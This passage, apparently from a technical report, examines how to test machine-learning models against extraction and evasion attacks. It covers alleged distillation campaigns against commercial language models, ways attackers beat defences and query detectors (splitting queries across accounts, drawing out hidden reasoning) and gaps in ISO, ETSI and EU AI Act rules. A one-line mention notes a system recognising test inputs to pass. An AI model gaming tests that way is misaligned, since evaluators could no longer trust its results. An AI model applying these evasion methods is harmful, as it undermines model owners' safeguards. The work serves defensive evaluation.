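| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June to July 2026 | Infobae |

Few image experiments with real data use more than 50,000 queries. The count for Alibaba is about 3,000 times that. A limit on each account is a poor guide to how many queries an attacker can send, because an attacker can use many accounts. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak. If each could send 50,000 queries, together they could send more than 175 million.

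Some of the alleged copying did not require the copier to have its own accounts. Anthropic says that companies bought transcripts from services that resell access to Claude, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Those requests would look like ordinary use because ordinary users wrote them. An extraction test that uses only artificial queries would miss this kind of copying.

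Other developers report similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation" but does not claim that anyone trained a model on the results. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that, according to Google, a single campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests.

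In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA endorsed the general accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, the advisory names six companies and describes billions of tokens taken over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

The three companies Anthropic accused in February had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the claims. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, request data and infrastructure, with confirmation from other companies in some cases, but outsiders cannot check the totals without its logs. Readers have reason to want independent confirmation because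 Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns in support of US export controls.

Its figures have also changed. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier accusation against Alibaba involving 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 1.6 million in the later count. Both counts could be right, since the periods overlap for only five weeks and traffic may have grown. The account numbers are harder to reconcile, though the later ones may cover only part of the operation.

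Even if the counts are correct, they measure the attacker's effort, not the quality of the resulting models. Anthropic says that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes the threat plausible but does not establish how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an earlier study that suggests a limit on what copying achieves. In it, open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but remained much less factual. The study used older models and far less data, so it is more useful as a warning about measurement than as a forecast, since readers who judged only whether the answers sounded alike would have overrated the copies.

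Claims of improvement have the same problem. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data attackers collected by 90 to 99%. A tenfold cut in data doesn't necessarily make a copy ten times worse, and it could matter little if the attacker already had more than enough.

Fidelity is a poor measure for language models because two good answers to a question rarely match word for word, and one model can answer differently each time. A tester can instead compare a model's scores on a set of tasks before and after training it on the target's answers, with a control model trained on the same number of answers from a public source. This measures gain in ability, which is closer to accuracy than to fidelity. In a related legal distinction, LawAI argues that "theft" misdescribes distillation because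 the copier never obtains the weights or the source code.

### Attacks that reveal training data

Membership inference and model inversion also use a model's answers to learn something secret, but about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether the model was trained on a record they already have. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs information about the training data, such as a recognisable image of a named person's face from a face recognition system. Because the draft European standard groups all three attacks as "confidentiality attacks", it is important to keep the metrics for these two separate from those for extraction.

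Membership inference is a yes-or-no question about each record, so testers count right and wrong answers. They usually take equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes 50% the score for guessing. Average accuracy can hide the worst harm, however. Suppose two attacks each examine 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

- The first flags 600 members and 400 non-members. Its accuracy is 60%, and 60% of its accusations are right.
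- The second flags ten members and one non-member. Its accuracy is 50.45%, barely better than guessing, but ten of its 11 accusations are right.

For those ten patients, the second attack is far more dangerous. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) therefore recommends reporting the share of members an attack identifies when it wrongly flags very few non-members, such as one in 1,000. By that measure, the second attack finds 1% of members, ten times as many as guessing would find.

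A test of model inversion has to measure how closely the reconstruction resembles the original. The tester can calculate the distance between the reconstructed picture and the real one, ask people to pick the right person from a line-up, or check whether a separate face recognition model identifies the person. These measures can give different results. A blurred average face may be close to every real face in pixel terms but identify nobody. The second model may also match a sharp reconstruction to the right person when a human would see no resemblance. The tester also needs a baseline here, because an attacker who guesses a patient's age from public statistics has learned nothing from the model.

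A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. If a developer fits a two-feature logistic regression to data from a million patients, an attacker can copy it exactly with three queries, but its three parameters reveal almost nothing about whether any particular patient was in the data. If a large network has memorised ten unusual patients, an attacker may fail for years to copy it but still learn about those patients from it.

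## Testing defences against extraction, and attacks that combine both steps

A supplier can make a model harder to copy by returning less information, altering the answers or blocking suspicious queries. It can also mark the model in order to recognise copies later. A laboratory tests any of these defences by running the same extraction attack with the defence off, with it on, and then with an attacker who knows about it. The laboratory also has to measure how the defence affects honest users, because refusing every query would prevent copying but make the service useless.

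### Returning less information

The bank could return only the label "forged" instead of a 0.93 probability of forgery, but honest customers would lose that detail along with the attacker. A lender that pays to use the detector could no longer pick out borderline licences for human review, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 would both come back as "forged".

To test this defence, a laboratory can collect labels and probabilities for the same pictures, train one copy on the labels and another on the probabilities, and compare how far each copy's fidelity exceeds the baseline. An adaptive attacker can make up for some of the lost detail with more queries, so the comparison needs to cover several query budgets. Several of the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed work from labels alone.

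Providers of language models often hide the model's reasoning, which is valuable for training a copy. In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September, attackers got around this by manipulating their exchanges with the models to draw out the hidden reasoning. They did not break any encryption or enter a database. A test that only checked whether the interface normally returns the reasoning would have missed this attack.

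Claude's API gives developers the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and they send it back with their next request. Anthropic now rejects that request if the instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed since, because distillers use such changes. Honest developers whose software makes these changes have to either rewrite the software or let the API drop the reasoning and have Claude answer without it.

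### Altering the answers

A supplier can also return full answers but make them less useful for training a copy. Antidistillation sampling does this for language models. It uses a small stand-in for the attacker's model to estimate which words would harm a copy trained on the text, then makes the supplier's model more likely to choose those words. Stronger settings harm the copy more but also give honest users more wrong answers.

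Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, retested the defence on 5,231 school maths problems. They considered only settings where the protected model still answered at least 70% of problems correctly. In the original evaluation, the defence could cut the copy's accuracy by about 40% while reducing the protected model's accuracy by 20%. But the attacker in that evaluation asked each question only once and trained on whatever answer it received.

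Libon and colleagues tested a slightly more careful attacker, who deleted the repeated passages that often appeared in the altered answers before training on them. This recovered much of the copy's lost accuracy without extra queries. An attacker who could also send twice as many queries, and repeat questions that had received wrong answers, recovered almost all of it at the three weakest settings. Some interfaces let users choose how an answer begins, and making every answer start with "First" added about five percentage points more.

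They also propose giving the attacker as many queries as an honest user would need, since honest users have to ask again when the defence spoils an answer. If every attempt had a 70% chance of being correct, an honest user would need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, queries per question, so the attacker's budget for 5,231 questions would be about 7,500. A stronger defence spoils more answers and so justifies a larger budget. With budgets set this way, the attacker recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at the stronger settings too. However, the attacker has to recognise wrong answers to know which questions to repeat. Recognising them is easy for maths problems with known solutions and much harder for legal advice.

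The measured effect of a defence can also depend on the extraction method. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three defences of this type against three attacks, with 1,000 queries each. Antidistillation sampling lowered the copy's accuracy by 3.5 points under QEDKS, an attack that generates its own follow-up questions, but raised it by 0.6 points under another attack. Seven of the nine changes in accuracy were smaller than one point, so retraining the copies might reverse some of them.

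It is also unclear how much these attacks extracted. In a related experiment without defences, a copy trained on 100 answers scored 60.7%, and one trained on 10,000 answers scored 60.5%. The copies started from capable public models, which may account for most of their scores. A defence can only remove gains that the attack produced, so a test also has to report the starting model's score.

Some defences alter only the answers to abnormal queries, so most honest users still get unaltered answers. These defences depend on recognising an attacker's queries, which *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarking, notes is difficult in practice.

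### Detecting suspicious queries

A query detector compares incoming queries with ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors that check queries in groups of 50. Two, MMD and SEAT, flagged all 20 groups from the QEDKS attack, which builds many of its queries from templates. When another attack drew its queries from a fixed pool, mostly prompts written by real users, MMD flagged none of the 20 groups and SEAT flagged one. An attacker who knows about such a detector can therefore evade it by sending ordinary queries.

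Neither detector flagged any honest groups, but the test set contained only four. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest groups would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a laboratory would need to test about 3,000 honest groups without a false alarm. The researchers had set the detectors' thresholds to flag about 5% of honest traffic.

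Even a low false alarm rate can affect many people. If a service has a million honest accounts and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it flags 1,000 customers. The table shows what happens if the same detector catches 90% of the accounts used for extraction.

| Extraction accounts | Extraction accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
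| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |

Reporting only the 90% detection rate would leave out the difference between these rows. It would also make crude detectors look good, since a program that flags everyone catches every attacker. The test report therefore needs to include the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate, and the operator needs an estimate of how many attackers there are.

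The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that its latest system has a false positive rate below 0.1%, but does not specify whether the rate counts accounts or requests. If it were 0.1% of requests and the errors were independent, a customer sending 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, penalties for persistent abusers include bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries, all of which would hurt a customer flagged by mistake. Anthropic's claim that it cut harvested data by 90 to 99% cannot replace a detection rate, because the company cannot directly count extraction it fails to notice.

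Per-account limits do little against an attacker with many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. Splitting queries across accounts can also defeat a detector. If the bank judges each account's queries in groups of 50, an attacker with 1,250 accounts can send 40 queries from each and collect 50,000 answers without completing a group. An extraction test's specification should therefore state how many accounts the attacker has and whether the detector can link them.

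Suppliers can also require extra computation for every query. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on trapping extraction attacks, describes schemes that do this without changing the answers. If the extra computation is the same for every query, an attacker cannot avoid it by opening more accounts, but it also burdens honest customers.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a supplier puts into a model's answers in the hope that a copy trained on them will reproduce it. In one scheme for language models, a secret key and the preceding words determine which quarter of the vocabulary the model slightly favours for the next word. In unmarked text, about 250 of every 1,000 words should be favoured ones. If a suspect model's text contains 300, the probability of a count that high by chance is about one in 5,000. For a classifier, the bank could return wrong labels for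 a few secret pictures and later check whether a suspect detector repeats the mistakes.

Honest users may see slightly different wording or an occasional wrong label. A fingerprint does not affect them, because the owner leaves the answers unchanged and compares how the two models respond to a set of chosen questions.

Liu and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive extraction by training copies on marked and unmarked answers. For the simplest attack, the watermark test gave a p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong by chance) of 0.32 for the copy trained on marked answers and 0.36 for the other, so it did not detect the watermark. For the QEDKS attack, the p-value was about one in 40 million for the copy trained on marked answers and almost the same for the copy trained on unmarked answers. Without the unmarked copy as a control, an owner could have taken the low p-value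 as proof and accused a developer whose model was never trained on watermarked answers.

The fingerprint test did no better. It measured how often each suspect model gave the target's answer to 508 multiple-choice questions, and compared three copies of the target with four models that were not extracted from it. A copy scored higher than one of the other models in only two of the 12 possible pairs. The highest score, 70.5%, came from one of those four, a model in the target's family. As with fidelity, competent models can give the same answers even when neither is a copy of the other.

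All these copies were trained on only 1,000 answers, and a campaign that collects millions might leave a clearer trace. An adaptive attacker can also try to erase the watermark by rewriting the answers before training. Liu and colleagues tested this by translating marked answers into French and back. The watermark score moved closer to the score for unmarked answers, but it had been too weak to prove anything even before the translation. Translation also lowered the copy's accuracy from 58% to 49%.

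Even a reliable watermark does not prevent copying. It can support a claim that a model learned from marked answers, but it does not identify who collected them, and the model's developer may have bought them from someone else. The owner also needs access to the suspect model, so a bank cannot test a copy of its detector that a forger keeps private.

### From a copy to an evasion attack

A forger who has copied the detector can run a gradient attack on the copy and submit only the finished picture to the bank. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this combination of extraction and evasion.

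The success of a combined attack depends on how often adversarial examples transfer from the copy to the original. Transfer rates varied widely in the substitute-model experiments described earlier: 35% for one substitute of Gmail's file classifier, 20% for 512 substitutes after Google added its defence, and two of 30 combinations for stickers on production cars.

These rates do not measure the whole attack, because the substitutes were not copies built from the target's answers. Oliynyk and colleagues found that many papers on the combined attack measure only transferability, not the copy's accuracy on the original task.

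In principle, a sound white-box evasion test also covers the combined attack. If no permitted change to a licence can fool the detector, no permitted change found using a copy of the detector can fool it either. If the detector's true robust accuracy is 90%, at most 10% of forgeries can get through using permitted changes, however good the copy is.

But suppose a laboratory tests evasion only from outside and allows 50 queries per forged licence. The detector passes because the attack runs out of queries. It also passes the extraction test because the copy's fidelity is 78%, just under the 80% limit. A real attacker could use 50,000 queries to build the copy, prepare 1,000 forgeries offline and submit each one once. At a transfer rate of 35%, the bank would accept 350 of them, even if both test results were accurate.

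A white-box test can miss the combined attack too if the detector rounds its inputs, which masks its gradients. A copy trained on the detector's answers does not have to include the rounding, so the copy's gradients may lead the attacker to errors that the laboratory's attack on the original did not find.

A copy also helps the attacker choose what to submit. At a robust accuracy of 90%, 100 of 1,000 forgeries can still be altered to pass. If the attacker cannot tell which 100 these are, about nine in ten submissions will fail. With a copy, the attacker can discard every forgery that the copy still rejects after alteration. If the copy accepts 120 altered licences and the bank accepts 80 of those, two-thirds of the submissions succeed, even though the detector meets its pass mark.

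Test frameworks can overlook combined attacks. Sharma and colleagues built the Landseer framework to test combinations of defences, but they assume that combining threats creates no new class of attack beyond those the combined defences address. This assumption keeps the number of experiments manageable, but a laboratory testing a product should check it.

A combined test would leave every defence switched on and give the attacker one allowance of queries and accounts to divide between copying the detector and submitting forgeries. It would report the share of all forgeries that the bank accepts and the share of submissions that succeed. It also needs a control attacker, who makes adversarial examples on a model trained without querying the detector. If the control's examples transfer just as well, stopping extraction would not have stopped the evasion, and the supplier would do better to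 make the detector more robust.

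## What international standards and guidance say about testing

Seven documents from standards bodies, counting the NIST taxonomy, bear on testing machine learning models against evasion or extraction attacks. Their public texts, abstracts and summaries do not specify any evasion test closely enough for two laboratories to expect the same result, and they include no extraction test.

The seven documents also differ in how binding they are. The NIST taxonomy is voluntary. Technical reports, such as ISO/IEC 24029-1 and TR 104 066 from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), give information without setting requirements. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance. ISO/IEC 24029-2, the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 and ETSI EN 304 223 contain requirements, though mostly about how a supplier should organise its work.

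### Naming the attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They also give each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.031 for model extraction. Citing these identifiers in a contract at least avoids a dispute over which attacks it covers.

The taxonomy groups attacks by what the attacker violates, so it lists model extraction under privacy compromises, next to membership inference. This grouping does not show testers how to measure the two attacks, which need different metrics. The index has separate lists for predictive AI, such as classifiers, and generative AI, such as chatbots. Model extraction appears only in the predictive list, although the largest alleged extraction campaigns of 2026 targeted language models.

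ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026 to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate security threats to AI systems. ISO sells the full text, but the abstract is public, and a consultancy's web page, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, outlines the contents. The standard has about a page on each of at least a dozen threats, including evasion and model stealing, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. That leaves little room for a test specification, and neither the abstract nor the outline mentions one. The outline also includes the theft of training data and prompts under "model stealing", which makes the term broader than extraction by query.

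ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems that use deep neural networks. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes the standard's 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. The summary does not mention budgets, metrics or pass marks for particular attacks. Meeting a baseline like this can show that a supplier follows sound security practice, but the supplier could meet it without knowing how often an attack on its product succeeds.

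### Choosing an attack

Of the seven documents, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) covers attack methods in the most detail. It describes 20 ways to make adversarial examples, 12 for a tester who knows the model's internals and eight for one who does not. A table rates most of them from "low" to "very high" on computing efficiency, query efficiency and the quality of the examples, which mainly means how small the changes to the input are. FGSM, for instance, is efficient but produces poor examples. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that gives the label the attacker wants, is slow but produces very good ones.

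The ratings come without numbers, and some contradict the text. The table rates Square Attack's query efficiency as low, but the text describes it as high. GenAttack, which evolves altered inputs with a genetic algorithm, is rated lower than ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's scores. Yet according to the text, GenAttack can need fewer queries than ZOO. A laboratory choosing a black-box attack for the bank's detector would need to know whether the table or the text is correct.

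ETSI gives few settings for the attacks, and those it gives come from early papers. Its example budget for FGSM is 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness levels. That is eight times the RobustBench budget for CIFAR-10. ETSI also cites a rule of thumb that sets the number of steps in an iterative attack to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 8 brightness levels, the rule gives 10 steps, whereas AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD for 100. The ETSI report describes Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, the methods that make up AutoAttack, but does not specify a set of attacks for testers to run.

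Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so ETSI considers it justifiable to build a database of them. Every laboratory could then use the same inputs at little cost. But examples made on other models may miss the errors of the model under test, and a developer could train a model to handle the examples in the database. ETSI warns testers to make sure a system does not recognise the test's adversarial examples and behave differently to pass.

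The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, issued for comment in 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. According to its two-sentence subclause on measuring adversarial robustness, a tester can measure the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", using methods such as FGSM, PGD and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" to produce the perturbation. The last example is odd, because mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings and is not normally a way to alter its inputs.

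Both sentences use the verb "can", which expresses a possibility in ISO/IEC documents, so the subclause does not oblige a supplier to run an attack. A supplier could also run FGSM alone and still cite the draft, even though FGSM would find no new errors on the detector that rounds its inputs.

The metric is ambiguous too. Suppose a detector classifies 900 of 1,000 licences correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 90 of those 900. One laboratory counts every wrong answer and reports a misclassification rate of 190 in 1,000, or 19%. Another counts only the errors that the attack caused and reports 90 in 900, or 10%. If the limit is 15%, the detector fails in the first laboratory and passes in the second, even though both ran the same attack with the same budget.

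### Measuring progress without counting successful attacks

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. ETSI describes similar measures for neural networks. The simplest is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate above some threshold. A finer version divides each neuron's normal range of values into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.

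ETSI's formula for neuron coverage counts a neuron only if *every* test input activates it. Taken literally, adding tests can never raise coverage and may lower it. Testers normally count a neuron as covered if at least one input activates it, which is presumably what ETSI intended.

Even with the right formula, high coverage is weak evidence of robustness. ETSI cites research that found only a limited correlation between them, and advises against relying on coverage alone. It suggests that testers stop when the model reaches a robustness goal, such as when no change to the input below a certain size alters the label. The tester must set this goal before testing, and ETSI does not propose a value.

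Two of the five approaches in the ISO/IEC draft also do not count successful attacks. One uses how steeply the model's outputs vary around an input to estimate the smallest change that would flip the label. The other measures the curvature of the surface formed by the outputs, on the theory that models with simpler surfaces are more robust. The draft recommends both for comparing models and advises against using either alone as an absolute assessment. They could help a supplier choose between two detectors, but could not show that the chosen one is good enough.

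Another of the draft's measures, Shannon entropy, could favour a model that is no more robust. Entropy describes how evenly a model spreads its probability across the possible labels, and is low when the model is confident. ISO/IEC treat low entropy across all predictions as a sign of greater robustness. The model described earlier, whose raw scores for two labels are 2 and 0, has an entropy of about 0.53 bits. Multiplying both scores by 100 reduces the entropy almost to zero and masks the gradient, so both the entropy and a standard attack could make the model look more robust, although exactly the same inputs still fool it.

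### Setting a threshold

All three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 let assessors set the pass mark. Part 1, from ISO/IEC (2021), is an overview that ISO sells, with a free preview of the opening clauses. The preview lists six steps: state the robustness goals and metrics, plan the tests in a written protocol, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system met its objective. It calls robustness evaluation "case-specific" because organisations need different goals and metrics.

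If the system misses its objective, the team returns to an earlier step, where it can add goals, change the metrics or replan the tests. This is sensible during development, when a failed test may show that the team measured the wrong thing. In a conformity assessment, however, a supplier allowed to change the metric after failing could turn the failure into a pass.

Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2023), covers mathematical proofs. The text in the free preview, which ends at the start of the clause on stability, requires users to define the range of inputs through clear attributes. In one example, the network has labelled a picture "car", and the property to prove is that it gives the same label to every version rotated by up to 5 degrees. This property precisely defines the allowed change and the required output, but the 5-degree limit is only an illustration, and users have to choose their own.

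According to the introduction to Part 2, these methods apply to all types of neural network but can have trouble with scale. The traffic-sign networks in the 2026 verification competition are a reason for caution.

The draft of Part 3 has the firmest rules on thresholds. Under it, a supplier must:

- specify the robustness objectives and metrics at the start of the project;
- set thresholds and justify them in the documentation;
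- compare the results for each part of the system's intended domain with the threshold for that part;
- test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations;
- repeat the assessment during operation with the same thresholds, as often as the risk warrants.

For three of its five approaches, the draft also says that a system passes if its drop in performance, its share of failed test cases or its estimated probability of failure is below a threshold. The draft gives no threshold values, so the supplier has to set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use case and good practice.

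Even with an honest justification, this leaves the supplier a lot of discretion. A supplier that sets no threshold at the start must set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". It could therefore measure the model first and then choose a threshold that the model will meet. The draft does not require anyone independent to approve the choice.

The rule for performance drops can also favour the worse product. Suppose the largest permitted drop is 12 percentage points. One detector's accuracy falls 15 points, from 95% on ordinary pictures to 80% under attack, so it fails. Another's falls 10 points, from 70% to 60%, so it passes, although it makes more errors with and without the attack. Requiring a minimum accuracy under attack as well would prevent this.

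The draft also doesn't make clear whether a pass applies to the neural network or to the AI system. Its title and scope refer to neural networks, but under its rules for passing, "the AI system" counts as robust even if the laboratory tested only the network.

These provisions may still change, because the ISO/IEC catalogue still listed the ISO/IEC (2026) draft as under development in June. The Greek standards body had invited comments on the draft from 2 February to 27 March 2026, and the ISO/IEC vote had closed by 28 April. The final text could add a fuller method for adversarial attacks or keep the two sentences unchanged.

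### The documents against the seven elements

The table shows how each document covers the seven elements of an evasion test. "Options" means the document lists possibilities, "user" means it leaves the decision to whoever applies it, and a dash means the element does not appear. Labels in brackets mark entries based on a preview, abstract, summary or draft.

| Document | Target | Goal | Knowledge | Budget | Procedure | Metric | Acceptance criterion |
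|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | Options | Options | Options | Options | Options | – | – |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (abstract and outline) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (summary by Help Net Security) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Model only | Options | Options | User | Options | Options | User |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 (preview) | User | – | – | – | User | Options | User |
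| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (preview) | Neural network | Options | – | User | Options | Options | User |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Unclear | Any wrong output | – | User | Options | Options | User |

No document in the table fixes a budget or a pass mark. TR 104 066 covers the most elements, but it is a catalogue for testers to choose from, and it excludes testing of how the model works with the rest of the system. The draft of Part 3 requires a threshold but does not mention the attacker's knowledge, so a supplier could run a black-box test, compare the result with a threshold chosen for a white-box attack, and pass more easily. (Knowledge matters less in Part 2, since a sound proof holds for every attacker who stays within the limits.)

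To test for evasion, a laboratory would have to supply at least the norm, the budget, the attack's implementation and settings, the rule for counting errors and the pass mark. It would also need its own checks for masked gradients and rule for when to run an adaptive attack.

### Why extraction has even less

The gap is wider for extraction, partly because of how the standards define robustness. ISO/IEC define it as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any ...". A detector that correctly answers 50,000 queries while an attacker copies it has maintained its performance. Extraction is not a robustness failure under this definition, so there is no reason to measure it in a series on assessing robustness.

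Guidance on extraction therefore comes from the security documents, which mostly describe threats and defences. NIST defines the attack, and ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice on it. A developer can use such advice to decide, for example, whether a model should return probabilities or only labels, but would need a test to find out how much returning only labels reduces a copy's fidelity.

ETSI includes substitute models in its catalogue, but only as a way to make adversarial examples for a black-box target. The report does not describe how to measure a substitute's quality or set a query budget for building it. It does describe differential testing, in which a tester gives two systems the same inputs and looks for cases where their outputs differ. ETSI uses this technique only to find faults in the system under test. Applied to a target and its substitute, it would also measure the substitute's fidelity,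 which is the share of inputs on which the two agree.

A laboratory would have to take the rest of the specification, including the attacker's data and the baseline model, from research. The draft European cybersecurity standard for AI, prEN 18282, also covers extraction.

### Should a standard specify the attack?

Attacks change faster than standards, which is a good reason not to specify particular attacks in a standard. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, according to ISO27001security, and took four years. If the committee had settled on an extraction test in the first year, the test would not have included the 2024 attack that recovered the final layer of commercial language models. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a similar problem, even though it lists attacks only as examples. It includes FGSM, from 2014, and the version of PGD with random starting points, from 2017, but not AutoAttack,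 which researchers published in 2020.

Developers can also tune a defence to any fixed list of attacks, such as AutoAttack. A general requirement to test against the strongest known attacks would at least let testers respond with other attacks.

Suitable test limits and thresholds also depend on the product. A limit of eight brightness levels makes sense for a photograph but not for an Android app or a loan application. The acceptable error rate depends on the harm, and a forged licence that opens a bank account does more damage than a spam message that reaches an inbox. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of risk for this reason, and the 24029 series leaves thresholds to the user for similar reasons.

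Because of this flexibility, nobody can compare the results. Suppose a supplier tests its detector with a budget of 2 brightness levels, finds a misclassification rate of 20%, and passes because it set its limit at 25%. A competitor allows 8 levels, finds a rate of 12% with an equally good attack, and fails because it set its limit at 10%. Every change of up to 2 levels is also within the 8-level budget, so the competitor's detector would misclassify at most about 12% with a budget of 2 levels. The more robust detector has therefore failed, even though both suppliers could have followed the draft of Part 3.

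Suppliers also have a commercial reason to prefer the weaker test. A company that pays for a skilled attacker will probably find more errors and report a worse score than a rival that runs FGSM. If customers see only that both products conform to the same standard, the company gets no credit for the harder test, which cost more and produced a worse score.

The comparison problem is serious enough to justify more specific standards, at least for evasion. The case for keeping standards general is weaker for stable elements, such as the definition of robust accuracy, than for attacks, which change quickly. A standard could fix the metric, the rule for counting errors and the contents of the test report, and put the list of attacks in a separate document that a committee revises more often. It could also require an adaptive attack, so that passing the listed attacks would not be enough.

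Differences between products are a reason to set separate budgets for licence photographs, malware and payments, but not a reason for two suppliers of licence detectors to choose different budgets for the same use.

Specific numbers are harder to defend for extraction. Researchers have not agreed on a query budget, and a limit of 50,000 queries might be far too low for one service and impossible to reach on another. A committee that set a figure now could give buyers false confidence or exclude a sound product. It could still require every supplier to measure fidelity at the same set of query budgets and compare the results with a model trained without queries. Buyers could then compare products even without an agreed pass mark.

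## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

The European Union's AI Act requires some products to resist attacks, but it doesn't specify a test, attack budget or pass mark. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out for public comment in May 2026.

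### Article 15

The duty applies to "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of some regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed sensitive uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. The bank's licence detector is probably not on the list, but its supplier (the "provider" in the Act) could still follow prEN 18282, which can also apply to systems that are not high-risk.

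Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics, but does not mention cybersecurity. Under paragraph 3, providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to also state there the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the system, but does not specify a metric for either.

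Paragraph 4 covers accidents. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those arising from contact with people or other systems. It suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A spare copy of the bank's detector can take over when a server fails, but it will accept the same forged licence as the original. Measures that satisfy paragraph 4 may therefore give no protection against an attacker.

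Paragraph 5 deals with attacks. Systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". This sentence has no "as possible". Read literally, it would rule out almost any image classifier, since even the best model on RobustBench's main list gets about a quarter of its pictures wrong under attack. The rest of the paragraph is softer. Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must include, "where appropriate", measures against:

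- manipulated training data;
- manipulated pre-trained components;
- inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion";
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

This list does not include extraction, and the opening sentence does not clearly cover it either, because copying the bank's detector by querying it does not alter the detector's use, outputs or performance. The duty to resist extraction therefore depends on the term "confidentiality attacks", which the Act does not define. Recital 76, part of the Act's preamble, slightly supports this duty by also mentioning attempts to compromise a system's "security properties".

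The word "unauthorised" could also cause disputes. A provider could argue that Article 15 does not oblige it to resist a customer who pays for access and sends 50,000 ordinary queries, because that customer has permission to use the detector. The obvious answer is that permission to use a service does not include permission to copy it, especially if the contract forbids copying.

The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in paragraph 5. For example, measures against extraction look appropriate for a company that sells a credit-scoring model online to hundreds of lenders and returns exact probabilities. They are perhaps unnecessary for a bank that uses a similar model only in its branches, where staff see "approve" or "decline". The phrase "where appropriate" helps to decide whether a provider needs a measure, but it does not help a laboratory decide whether 85% robust accuracy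 is enough.

### From a legal duty to a standard

According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), technical standards define how to meet the Act's requirements. The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. National standards bodies then collect comments and vote on the draft in a public enquiry. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission can cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

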